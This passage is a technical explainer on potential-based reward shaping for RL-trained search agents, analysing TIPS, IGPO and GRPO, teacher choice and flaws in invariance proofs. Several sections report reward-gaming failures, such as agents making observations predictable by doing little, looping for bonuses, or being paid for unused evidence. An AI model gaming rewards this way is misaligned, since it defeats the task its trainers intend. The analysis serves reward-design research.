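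The low scores probably reflect the model, training questions and tools much more than the reward. The agents had learned to answer factual questions in up to four searches, and the test used a search engine that matches keywords. Tao and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions that require longer chains of evidence, with up to 60 tool calls per rollout and a search engine that matches meaning. Their model scored 30.0 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus with GRPO alone and 35.6 per cent with their turn rewards.

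### What the teacher costs

Xie and colleagues estimate that scoring adds about 12 per cent to the computation of a PPO training step. The measured time per step rose by more, 18 per cent for the 3B model (from 30.6 to 36.0 seconds) and 16 per cent for the 7B model (from 93.0 to 108.2 seconds).

Scoring more often would add little computation, because the teacher can store its internal results for the transcript and reuse them at every scoring point. By the paper's formula, the answers account for less than 3 per cent of the scoring work, and almost all the rest is the teacher's single run over the transcript. IGPO has a lower overhead because it avoids this run by adding the answers to a run that training already needs. *IG-Search* reports 6.4 per cent more time per step for its own search rewards.

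A lagged teacher also takes up memory. PPO already needs the policy, the critic and a copy of the starting model for the drift penalty, so the teacher is a fourth set of weights. *NOVER* keeps the extra memory small by training only an adapter, a small add-on with about 0.4 per cent as many parameters as the model, so the policy and the scorer share all the other weights.

The reward can also change training time by changing the length of responses. At 7B, responses averaged 1,607 tokens with TIPS and 810 with PPO, and a TIPS step took 71 per cent longer. At 3B, TIPS responses were less than half as long as PPO's, and its steps took about half the time. It therefore helps to measure the time spent on scoring separately from the change in time caused by longer or shorter rollouts.

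### How large the turn reward should be

The constant α sets the size of the turn rewards relative to the outcome reward of 1. Xie and colleagues recommend a short pilot run to measure how much the potential typically changes in a turn. They then choose α so that the average absolute turn reward is about 0.2. For their models, this gave values of α between 0.05 and 0.3.

They also tried adjusting α during training to keep the average turn reward within a target range. The table shows the relative change in exact match compared with PPO.

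| Average size of turn reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.05 | +1.4% | 0% (crashed) | 0% |
| 0.05–0.3 | +7.3% | +11.9% | +11.4% |
| 0.3–1.0 | −3.4% | +3.1% | 0% |

Very small rewards made little difference and did not stop the 7B run from crashing. Large rewards lost most or all of the benefit, and made Qwen3-4B worse than PPO. The middle range was best for all three models, but it is wide, and the experiment does not show whether 0.2 is better than 0.1.

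In theory, these rewards don't change which policy is best, but their size still matters a lot because α affects how training reaches that policy. Larger rewards make the returns vary more and give the critic more to predict. Even an average of 0.2 per search adds up over a rollout, since four searches could together earn or lose 0.8, nearly as much as a correct answer earns.

### How often to refresh the teacher

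Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, replacing the teacher every 1, 100, 200, 250 or 500 updates. The runs lasted 500 updates, so at the longest interval the teacher never changed. Intervals near 200 worked best, with 100 and 250 close behind. Both models did worse with a fixed teacher but still beat PPO.

They explain that a teacher that changes too often makes the rewards noisy, while one that never changes becomes outdated as the policy changes. They report that every refresh interval from 100 to 500 beat PPO, but they don't claim this for refreshing at every update. Refreshing at every update is close to how IGPO's scorer works, and IGPO did well in its original experiments. The critic may explain the difference, because it has to adjust as the rewards change and IGPO doesn't have one.

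This is weak evidence for any particular interval. In a run of 500 updates, an interval of 200 gives two refreshes, and an interval of 250 gives one before the end. A longer run, or one with a higher learning rate, could have a different best interval. How far the policy has moved since the last refresh probably matters more than the number of updates.

### Which model should be the teacher

The teacher can be a different model from the policy, and a stronger one might be better at recognising useful evidence. Xie and colleagues tested this with two policies and three teachers, keeping the other training settings the same. The table gives average exact match, with PPO's score for comparison.

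| Policy | PPO, no teacher | Lagged copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B after TIPS training | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

The 7B policy did at least seven points worse with either of the other models as teacher than with no teacher. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher's closeness to the policy matters more than its strength. They argue that if the teacher differs too much from the policy, a document that makes the answer more likely for the teacher may not help the policy.

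The TIPS paper describes both alternative teachers as at least as strong as the policy, but its results don't support this for Llama. Even after TIPS training, Llama3.1-8B averaged 40.3, below both policies. Only the trained Qwen3-4B, at 48.4, was clearly stronger than the 7B policy. One pairing with a clearly stronger teacher is weak evidence that teacher strength doesn't matter, and the teachers also differed in other ways.

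The policy's own copy was refreshed, while the other teachers apparently stayed fixed, but this difference can explain only part of the gap. The 7B policy still beat PPO when its own copy never changed, so it lost less than 4.4 points without refreshes, compared with about 12 when another model was the teacher.

The size of the rewards could matter more. Two models can identify the same searches as useful but differ in how sharply their probabilities change. If α stayed the same, a new teacher could have pushed the turn rewards out of the range that works. The 7B policy still gained 3.1 per cent with large rewards, so size alone may not explain a score of 30. But a fair test would use a separately chosen α for each teacher.

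Another possibility is that the teacher has already learned facts that the policy must look up. Suppose the teacher gives the film director's correct birth year a probability of 60 per cent before any search. Finding the year can then raise the potential by at most about 0.5, even if the policy gave that year almost no probability. The stronger model is a worse teacher in this case because its score depends less on the evidence that the policy needs. This would fit Xie and colleagues' explanation, but it suggests that the two models need to be close in which facts they have learned.

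A good agent may also be a poor scorer for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studied teachers that score a student model's own words. The teachers could take over from the student and finish the task, yet their scores did not penalise the student for wasting turns. This finding does not apply directly to TIPS, whose teachers score the gold answer instead.

The format in which the answer is scored could have a similar effect. TIPS's pseudocode places the gold answer directly after the search results, without the short reasoning sentence and answer tags that IGPO adds to keep formatting from distorting the score. The distortion may be worse for a heavily trained agent or for a model from another family.

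The best evidence that closeness matters comes from the Qwen3-4B policy. Its alternative Qwen teacher was a trained version of the same model, so teacher and policy had much the same knowledge and format. Yet this teacher improved on PPO by only 1.7 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for the lagged copy. The lagged copy's lead over this teacher is 2.5 points, and confirming it would take repeated runs.

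Even a copy of the policy can score a search wrongly. Xie and colleagues show a rollout in which a detailed query returned a page containing the correct answer, *Watchmen*, but the turn received a small negative reward. They suggest this may be noise. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) calls such likelihood scores potentially unreliable and avoids them. Instead, after each search, a separate model writes an answer from the evidence so far, and the reward is the change in that answer's score. Generating an answer each time is slower than scoring a known one.

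A precaution that needs less compute is to test a teacher on finished rollouts before training. The designer can check how often its score rises when a search first returns the gold answer, and how much the score changes after searches that found nothing. The designer can also use these rollouts to choose α for that teacher.

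## What potential-based shaping guarantees

Even a carefully chosen scorer will sometimes misjudge a search, as in the *Watchmen* rollout. According to the theory of potential-based shaping, if the turn rewards have a certain form, a bad potential may slow training or make it erratic, but it can't change which policy is best for the task. For language models, however, a reward that meets all the theory's conditions also loses much of the effect that designers want from turn rewards.

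### The theorem and its converse

The theory treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each move and a discount γ. For a search agent, the state is the transcript so far, and an action is whatever the agent writes in its next turn. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds the following to the task's reward for a move from s to s′:

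F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based reward F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the task's transitions and rewards. They also proved that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy look best under some transitions and task rewards.

The converse still allows some other bonuses to be harmless. Doubling the outcome reward, for example, adds a bonus that isn't potential-based but leaves the best policy unchanged. To know that such a bonus is harmless, though, the designer has to know something about the particular task.

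*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, uses a bicycle example to show how a bonus can go wrong. A cyclist moves along a row of positions toward a goal worth 100, and each move has a reward of −1. The designer adds 3 for every move forward and nothing for a move back. Riding forward and back now earns 3 − 2 = 1, so the cyclist does best by repeating this loop and never reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back subtracts 3 and the round trip earns −2, as it did without shaping. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist with this kind of one-sided bonus rode in circles around its starting point.

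Bonuses for language-model agents can fail in the same way. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a controller that decides when an agent should retrieve, check, revise or submit. They prove that a bonus for a type of action, such as checking, can change the best policy, and warn that it may favour unnecessary steps. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish.

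### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and let U be its discounted return without shaping. Shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential except the first and last appears twice with the same power of γ, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These pairs cancel, which leaves

shaped return = U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

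If the last potential is zero, the shaped return is U − Φ(s₀). The same sum works from any later state to the end of the rollout. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity with shaping. Averaging over all the ways the rollout could continue gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action available in a state, so an action that was better by 0.2 is still better by 0.2. As Klassen points out, the equation holds for any policy, so a policy that is close to optimal with shaping is equally close without it.

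The film-director example shows the cancellation with γ = 1. The transcript's potential is −5.0 at the start, and the theorem requires it to be zero once the agent has answered.

| Turn | Shaping reward, successful rollout | Shaping reward, failed partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 (answers) | 0.3 | 5.0 |
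| Total | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the outcome rewards of 1 and 0 included, the returns are 6 and 5, so the successful rollout is ahead by exactly 1, as it was without shaping. The failed rollout must receive a shaping reward of 5.0 for its wrong answer, because otherwise the two rollouts' shaping totals would differ and the guarantee would not hold.

### The conditions, with counterexamples

The potential must depend on the state, not on the action the agent is about to take. Suppose action A has a true value of 1.0 and action B has a true value of 0.8. If the designer subtracts 0.5 for A and nothing for B, A falls to 0.5 and B looks better. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that with an action-dependent potential, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action.

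A language-model agent's state includes what it has already written, so the potential may depend on that text. The potential may also use the gold answer, which the agent can't see, because that answer is fixed before the agent acts. A reward breaks the condition if its "before" score includes text from the current turn. Suppose the potential is −4.9 at the end of one turn. In the next turn, the agent writes down a wrong guess that lowers it to −6.0, and a page of useless results then brings it back to −4.9. The turn gains 1.1 if the reward is measured from just before the results, but 0 if it is measured from the end of the previous turn.

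The task and the shaping reward must also use the same γ. For example, suppose two routes each take two steps and have potentials of zero at the start and end. Route A passes through a state with a potential of 10 and ends with a reward of 0.5. Route B passes through a state with a potential of zero and ends with a reward of 1. With a task discount of 0.9, A is worth 0.45 and B is worth 0.9. If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping reward, A receives +10 and then −10, but the discount shrinks the second term to −9. A is then worth 1.45, more than B. With γ = 0.9 in the shaping reward, the first term is +9, so the two terms cancel and A is worth 0.45 again.

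In tasks that end, the final potential must be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which two end states have nonzero potentials. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for moving to the first and 100 + 10γ for moving to the second. The agent therefore prefers the first, despite its lower task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

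This also applies when a rollout stops because the agent has used up its turns. The last state then counts as an end state and needs a potential of zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue. Setting the final shaping reward to zero instead does not work, as Grześ shows, because the difference in potential moves one step earlier. In the film-director example, that rule would give the successful rollout a shaping total of 4.7 and the failed one 0. An agent that found the year but then answered wrongly would receive 4.7, while one that guessed correctly without changing the potential would receive only 1.

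For search agents, the guarantee depends mostly on this condition. A transcript only gets longer, so the agent can't return to an earlier state, and a designer can write almost any turn reward as a difference in potential. For example, a flat bonus of 0.1 per search is the change in a potential equal to 0.1 times the number of searches so far. The bonus still rewards needless searches, because nothing subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end. So a reward isn't safe just because it is a difference between two scores.

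The potential may change during training, as long as the value recorded when the agent reaches a state is also used as the starting value for the next step. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* for rewards of the form γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′.

Suppose the trainer replaces the scorer after turn 1 of the example rollout, and the new scorer gives the same transcript −4.0 instead of −4.9. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the repeated search in turn 2 starts from the recorded −4.9 and earns 0.9 only because the scorer changed, but the shaping total remains 5.0. Rescoring both ends of the turn with the new scorer gives the repeated search zero, which seems fairer, but it reduces the total to 4.1, and the size of the reduction depends on which transcript the agent had when the scorer changed.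 Replacing the scorer only between rollouts avoids the problem.

### Shaping as a different starting point

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to understand the theorem. He considers Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The size of the move depends on the gap between the two:

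r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Now take two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some set of estimates. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate. For the first, the gap is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

For the second, it is

r + γ · max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential Φ(s) to a learner's initial action-value estimates. If a learner with shaping and an unshaped learner with these initial estimates have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the learners choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, which depend only on how the estimates compare.

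The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Devlin and Kudenko point out that the equivalence also requires a fixed potential, because starting values can't reflect later changes to it.

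The same algebra applies to the critic in PPO, even though language-model training does not use a table of estimates. A critic that predicts V′ from shaped rewards produces the same advantages as one that predicts V′ + Φ from unshaped rewards. Whether shaping makes the critic's task easier depends on how closely the potential tracks the chance of success.

Suppose the agent in the example succeeds 50 per cent of the time from the question alone, 80 per cent once it knows the director, and 100 per cent once it has found the year. The potential is multiplied by a constant α, as in TIPS.

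| Point in the rollout | Correct prediction without shaping | With shaping, α = 0.1 | With shaping, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| After finding the director | 0.80 | 1.29 | 5.7 |
| After finding the year | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.3 |

With α = 0.1, the predictions span 0.29 instead of 0.5, so the critic has somewhat less to learn. With α = 1, they span 4.4, and the critic has to undo a large potential before it is useful. This may partly explain why large turn rewards did badly in Xie and colleagues' experiments. At either scale, the critic has to learn the value of the bridge step without help from the potential, which barely changes there.

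### Why exact shaping works only as a baseline

With γ = 1 and full returns, the effect on a policy-gradient update is easy to write down. If sₜ₋₁ is the transcript before turn t, the shaped return-to-go is

G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ₋₁)

The potential comes from before the agent acted, so subtracting it is the same as using it as a baseline, and a baseline doesn't change the average update. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1. The average contribution of the potential is

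Φ(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. So the 4.6 for finding the year gives turn 3 no extra credit on average. A designer who introduced turn rewards to move credit toward good searches has, with exact shaping, moved none.

Shaping can still make individual updates more or less noisy. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their returns are 1 and 0. For the parameter that favours the first action, the update is +0.5 after the first action and 0 after the second, an average of 0.25. Subtracting a potential of 0.5 from both returns makes both updates exactly 0.25, which removes the noise. Subtracting a potential of −5 turns the returns into 6 and 5 and the updates into +3.0 and −2.5. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take far more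 samples.

A log-probability of −5 is thus a poor baseline on its own, though a critic or a group average can remove most of the offset. In PPO with γ and λ both set to 1, a perfect critic would remove the offset entirely and leave the same advantages as with no turn rewards. Exact shaping can help only by reducing noise or making an imperfect critic's task easier, and any other benefit must come from breaking one of the theorem's conditions. When λ is below 1, the update relies partly on the critic's predictions, so shaping can change even the average update while those predictions are wrong.

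In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a potential close to the ideal, the policy's own chance of success. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments and estimated that chance at each cut by sampling four continuations. They then added the change in the estimate over each segment to GRPO's usual advantage. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with GRPO alone. With equal numbers of generated tokens, it was 14.3 points less accurate, because the continuations took up 91 per cent of the tokens. Information-gain rewards need no continuations, so the equal-token result has little bearing on them. The equal-update result suggests that even a very good potential may bring only a modest gain per update.

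### Cancellation in GRPO

In GRPO with one score per rollout, exact shaping has no effect. Every rollout in a group starts from the same question, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every score. The group's mean shifts by the same amount and its standard deviation doesn't change. In the example, outcome rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do shaped returns of 6 and 5.

Exact shaping therefore can't help with questions on which every rollout fails. All the shaped returns would be 5.0 and all the advantages zero, however close some rollouts came to succeeding. IGPO gets a training signal from such groups only because it departs from exact shaping.

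If each turn has its own advantage, the cancellation holds only on average over many actions from the same transcript. The rollouts in a group share the question but soon diverge, so a group usually contains just one action from each later transcript. The potentials therefore affect the update, partly as noise. Another problem is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make very small rewards large.

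*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) documents a severe case of this. At every step, an agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The agent's added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a rollout, compared with 10 for completing the task. Yet every run that combined this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agents ended up making nearly perfect predictions but completing almost no tasks.

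When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome rewards are identical and only the small added rewards vary. If sᵢ is one of these rewards before multiplication by its coefficient c, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, normalisation gives

(c·sᵢ − c·s̄) / (c·σ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the added reward's coefficient, so a difference of 0.01 can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1 per cent or less. Removing only this division restored success to the level of training without the added reward.

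This reward did not meet the theorem's conditions, because the score depended on what the agent had just written and the final score was not set to zero. It was also easy to exploit, since an agent can make its observations predictable by doing very little. The probability of a gold answer that the agent can't see is harder to manipulate. But the same algebra applies to any turn reward, so a small coefficient does not ensure a small effect under this normalisation.

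### Negative potentials and the idle turn

Log-probabilities are never positive, which causes trouble when γ is below 1. If the agent does nothing useful and the potential stays at −5, the shaping reward with γ = 0.95 is

0.95 × (−5) − (−5) = +0.25

The bridge step, which raises the potential from −5.0 to −4.9, earns

0.95 × (−4.9) − (−5) = +0.345

An idle turn thus earns almost three-quarters as much as the bridge step. Even a slightly harmful turn earns a positive reward, since a fall in potential from −5.0 to −5.2 gives +0.06. The reward is positive for any fall smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the size of the potential, which is 0.26 here. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives this limit, although its printed inequality is reversed. Because the limit grows with the size of the potential, the problem with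 negative potentials is worst where the potential is furthest from zero, usually at the start of a search, and not close to the goal as the paper states.

The shaping reward for an idle turn does not increase the full return. From a state with a potential of −5, the shaping rewards up to the end of the rollout always have a discounted sum of 5. If the agent idles for one turn, it earns 0.25, and the remaining shaping rewards are worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 because they come one turn later. The total is still 5, but idling delays the outcome reward, which makes it worse than useful work.

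The training algorithm may not apply this correction. A method that credits each turn with only its own reward omits it. In PPO with λ well below 1, the correction depends on the critic predicting that the state after an idle turn is still worth about 5 in shaping rewards. If a new critic predicts zero everywhere, idling looks like a gain of 0.25. Ending the rollout immediately with a wrong answer looks even better, because it raises the potential from −5 to zero and earns 5.0.

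IGPO and TIPS avoid the idle-turn problem by setting γ = 1, which makes the reward for an idle turn exactly zero. Any exact shaping with negative potentials still gives a large reward for stopping early, whatever the value of γ.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Müller and Kudenko studied a related problem, a mismatch between the early rewards and a learner's initial estimates, and tried to correct it by adding a constant to the potential. For every state except the end states, they use

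Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

This adds b to each reward before the final step and leaves the order of the states unchanged. They chose b to cancel the influence of the initial estimates and of any fixed reward the task gives at each step. If the estimates are zero and the task gives no reward before the end, their formula makes b zero, so the agent still receives 0.25 for idling at a potential of −5. A designer could remove this reward with the same kind of shift by setting b to −0.25, which adds 5 to the potential. The table shows the shaping rewards for the example rollout with γ = 0.95.

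| Turn | Original potential | Potential shifted by +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.345 | 0.095 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.245 | −0.005 |
| 3 (finds the year) | 4.615 | 4.365 |
| 4 (answers) | 0.3 | −4.7 |
| Discounted total | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The shift gives the bridge step and the repeated search rewards of opposite sign, but the shaping reward on the last turn is now −4.7. Even with an outcome reward of 1, a correct answer receives −3.7 on that turn. A learner that doesn't yet take full returns into account could learn to avoid answering just when it has found the evidence.

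The paper's experiments show both effects. On a grid where the agent received a reward only at the goal, Q-learning found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched its initial estimates. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift again did best, but some runs converged quickly and others not at all. The shift had made the potentials very negative, so every ending, even running out of time, earned a large reward, and some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out. With neural networks, the size of the shift mattered little in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, as long as it was not in the wrong direction. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, only two of the tested shifts worked reliably.

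These are small control problems with learners that estimate values, so the results may not carry over to language models. Müller and Kudenko expect the method to be less useful for short episodes that often hit a time limit. A search agent with four or ten turns is close to that case.

For robot tasks, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9 and sets it to zero at the end. The goal is worth 1, so reaching it always brings a positive reward. A similar limit would suit the film-director example. With α = 0.1 and a shift of +0.5, the potential runs from 0 at the start to 0.47 after the year is found. A correct answer then brings a reward of +0.53 and a wrong one −0.47. Because the question is part of the state, the shift can differ between questions without breaking the theorem's conditions.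 A designer could therefore subtract each question's own starting potential.

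## Checking whether a given reward keeps the guarantee

A designer can test a turn reward against these conditions by adding up everything it pays from some turn to the end of the rollout. Suppose each turn earns α times the change in potential, γ is 1, and the rollout ends with transcript sₙ. From turn t onward, the added rewards sum to

α · [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)]

The agent reached sₜ₋₁ before turn t, so its action at turn t cannot change Φ(sₜ₋₁). That leaves the final potential, Φ(sₙ), which determines whether the guarantee holds. The best policy does not change if Φ(sₙ) has the same value for every possible ending. Otherwise, training maximises the outcome reward plus α times Φ(sₙ), which is a different task from maximising the outcome reward alone.

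The full check has four steps:

1. Write out this sum for a good and a bad rollout of the same question and compare what is left. Include rollouts that run out of turns or break the answer format.
2. Compare the discount in the shaping reward with the discount in the return.
3. Follow the rewards through clipping, weighting and normalisation, and add them up again after each operation.
4. Find out which model computes the potential, what text it reads and when its weights change.

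Yi and Song define the final potential as zero, which avoids a leftover term. In their experiments, they set the potential to zero everywhere, so they used no shaping.

Leftover potential at the end of a rollout matters most when the rollout is short, because its weight in the return is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained a PPO agent to cross small grids in at most 324 moves with a discount of 0.99. They kept the usual potential when time ran out, but it had little effect on the return because 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04. For a search agent with four searches and γ = 1, the leftover potential counts in full.

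### Testing the proof for TIPS

Xie and colleagues describe TIPS as policy-invariant, and their proof uses the sum above. Let G be the return from any token in turn k without the turn rewards, and G′ the return with them. Adding up the rewards from turn k to the last turn n gives

G′ = G + α · [Φ(Sₙ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)]

The proof then assumes that Φ(Sₙ) = 0, which leaves

G′ = G − αΦ(Sₖ₋₁)

All actions in turn k now have the same offset, so their order is unchanged. This holds as long as the final potential is zero. According to the paper, a designer can always ensure this "by subtracting a constant" from the potential.

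That step fails. Subtracting a constant c from every potential changes no reward, because c cancels in each difference:

[Φ(Sₖ) − c] − [Φ(Sₖ₋₁) − c] = Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)

Subtracting a single constant c also can't make the final potential zero for every rollout. In the film-director example, the final potential is −0.3 for the successful rollout and −5.0 for the failed one, so c = −0.3 makes the first zero but the second −4.7. A separate constant for each rollout would make both zero, but the starting potentials would then be −4.7 and 0, even though both rollouts start from the same question. The potential would no longer be a function of the state, and the added rewards would still total 4.7α and 0, respectively.

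The fix is to set the potential to zero at the last step and leave it unchanged at every earlier one, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) does for exploration bonuses. TIPS would then add one more shaping reward, −αΦ(Sₙ), when the agent answers. With α = 0.1, this reward would be 0.03 for the successful rollout and 0.5 for the failed one.

The pseudocode in the TIPS paper has no such final reward. It computes one score for the question and one after each segment of the transcript, then takes the differences between neighbouring scores. The paper uses this pseudocode to estimate computing costs, so the released program may do more. But the paper never mentions a bonus of 0.5 for a badly researched wrong answer, which would be a striking feature of the method. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should check the code for this final reward.

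### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

If the program does not zero the final potential, TIPS maximises the outcome plus α times the final potential. The table shows the effect on four possible rollouts of the film-director question. "Good evidence" means the potential rose from −5.0 to −0.3, and "no evidence" means it stayed at −5.0.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Total with α = 0.1 | Total with α = 0.3 |
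|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, correct answer | 1 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| No evidence, lucky correct answer | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good evidence, wrong answer | 0 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| No evidence, wrong answer | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent that found the year and then misread it earns 4.7α, and the lucky guesser earns 1. The agent that misread the year therefore earns more when α exceeds about 0.21, which is within the range of 0.05 to 0.3 that Xie and colleagues used. Their rule for choosing α does not prevent this, because it limits the average reward per turn, not the total. The six searches in the example and its failed partner change the potential by 0.78 on average, so an average turn reward of 0.2 requires α = 0.26, and the agent that misread the year would then earn 1.2.

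For long answers, the flip can happen at a much smaller α, because TIPS does not divide by the answer's length. *CIGPO* recorded gains of up to 29 without this division, so the final potentials of two rollouts could plausibly differ by 20. In that case, any α above 0.05 is enough to cause the flip.

The best policy can stay the same even when a pair of rollouts is reversed, because an agent that finds good evidence and also answers correctly still earns the most. The leftover does not directly favor wrong answers either. Once the agent has finished searching, its final potential is fixed, and a correct answer earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one. The best policy changes only if the agent must choose between evidence that the scorer rates more highly and a better chance of being right.

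Such choices can arise even with a small α. Suppose one search plan reliably brings the potential to −1.0, after which the agent answers correctly 40 per cent of the time. A riskier plan finds the answer half the time, which brings the potential to −0.1, and the agent then answers correctly. Otherwise it turns up a page about a different person with the same name, and the potential falls to −10. The risky plan is correct 50 per cent of the time, but its average final potential is −5.05. The safe plan therefore gets a higher average reward when 4.05α exceeds 0.1, or when α is above about 0.025. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, this objective makes an agent avoid gambles that would improve its accuracy.

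If the final potential isn't set to zero, the scorer also becomes part of the objective. Xie and colleagues argue that refreshing the teacher only changes a baseline. That is true with exact shaping, but without the zero, each new teacher changes the objective slightly. This could help explain why the 7B policy did so badly with another model as its teacher. However, a poor potential can also do damage through noise alone, so the result doesn't show whether TIPS sets the final potential to zero.

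The same uncertainty makes it unclear why the method outperformed PPO. Exact shaping could have helped only by reducing noise or making the critic easier to train. If the final potential was not zero, part of the improvement may have come from rewarding agents for evidence they failed to use. Comparing runs with and without the final correction would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not include this comparison.

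### Rewarding only new highs

Xie and colleagues also tried a version of TIPS that never penalises a turn. It keeps the highest potential so far, Fₖ, and pays only when a turn raises it:

Iₖ = α · (Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁)

Suppose the potential rises from −5.0 to −0.3 and then falls to −3.0 after a misleading page. Ordinary TIPS gives rewards of 4.7α and then −2.7α, for a total of 2.0α. The history-max version gives 4.7α and then 0.

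The rewards from turn k to the end add up to α(Fₙ − Fₖ₋₁), where Fₖ₋₁ is the maximum before turn k and Fₙ is the final maximum. This sum depends on the action in turn k, because the final maximum includes turn k and every later turn. A search in turn k that finds the year raises Fₙ to −0.3, while a search that finds nothing may leave it at −5.0. In that case, the sum differs by 4.7α between two actions taken from the same transcript. The paper's claim that the rewards preserve the best policy because their sum does not depend on the actions within the turn is therefore wrong.

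A running maximum can still be a valid potential, because it depends only on the transcript. Setting it to zero at the end would make this reward exact shaping too.

With the 7B model, the history-max version averaged 35.20 per cent exact match, compared with 40.93 for ordinary TIPS in the same set of experiments and 37.28 for PPO with no turn rewards. Xie and colleagues suggest that the history-max version does worse because it discards useful information about harmful turns, which is plausible. The broken guarantee can't be the whole reason, because ordinary TIPS also breaks the guarantee if its final potential isn't zero.

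An agent can't collect history-max rewards over and over. Wang and colleagues note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that one-time milestone bonuses don't accumulate either, but can still change which runs score best. Deleting negative gains is more dangerous, because the agent can then earn reward by going back and forth, like the cyclist in Klassen's example. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their grid agents this kind of bonus, which counted moves toward the goal and ignored moves away from it, and none of the 20 runs learned the task.

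### How normalisation changes the sum in IGPO

IGPO makes no final correction, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the method preserves the best policy.

Normalisation also changes the sum itself. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of all the gains in a group. A rollout with m search turns receives a total of

(Φₘ − Φ₀ − m·μ) / σ

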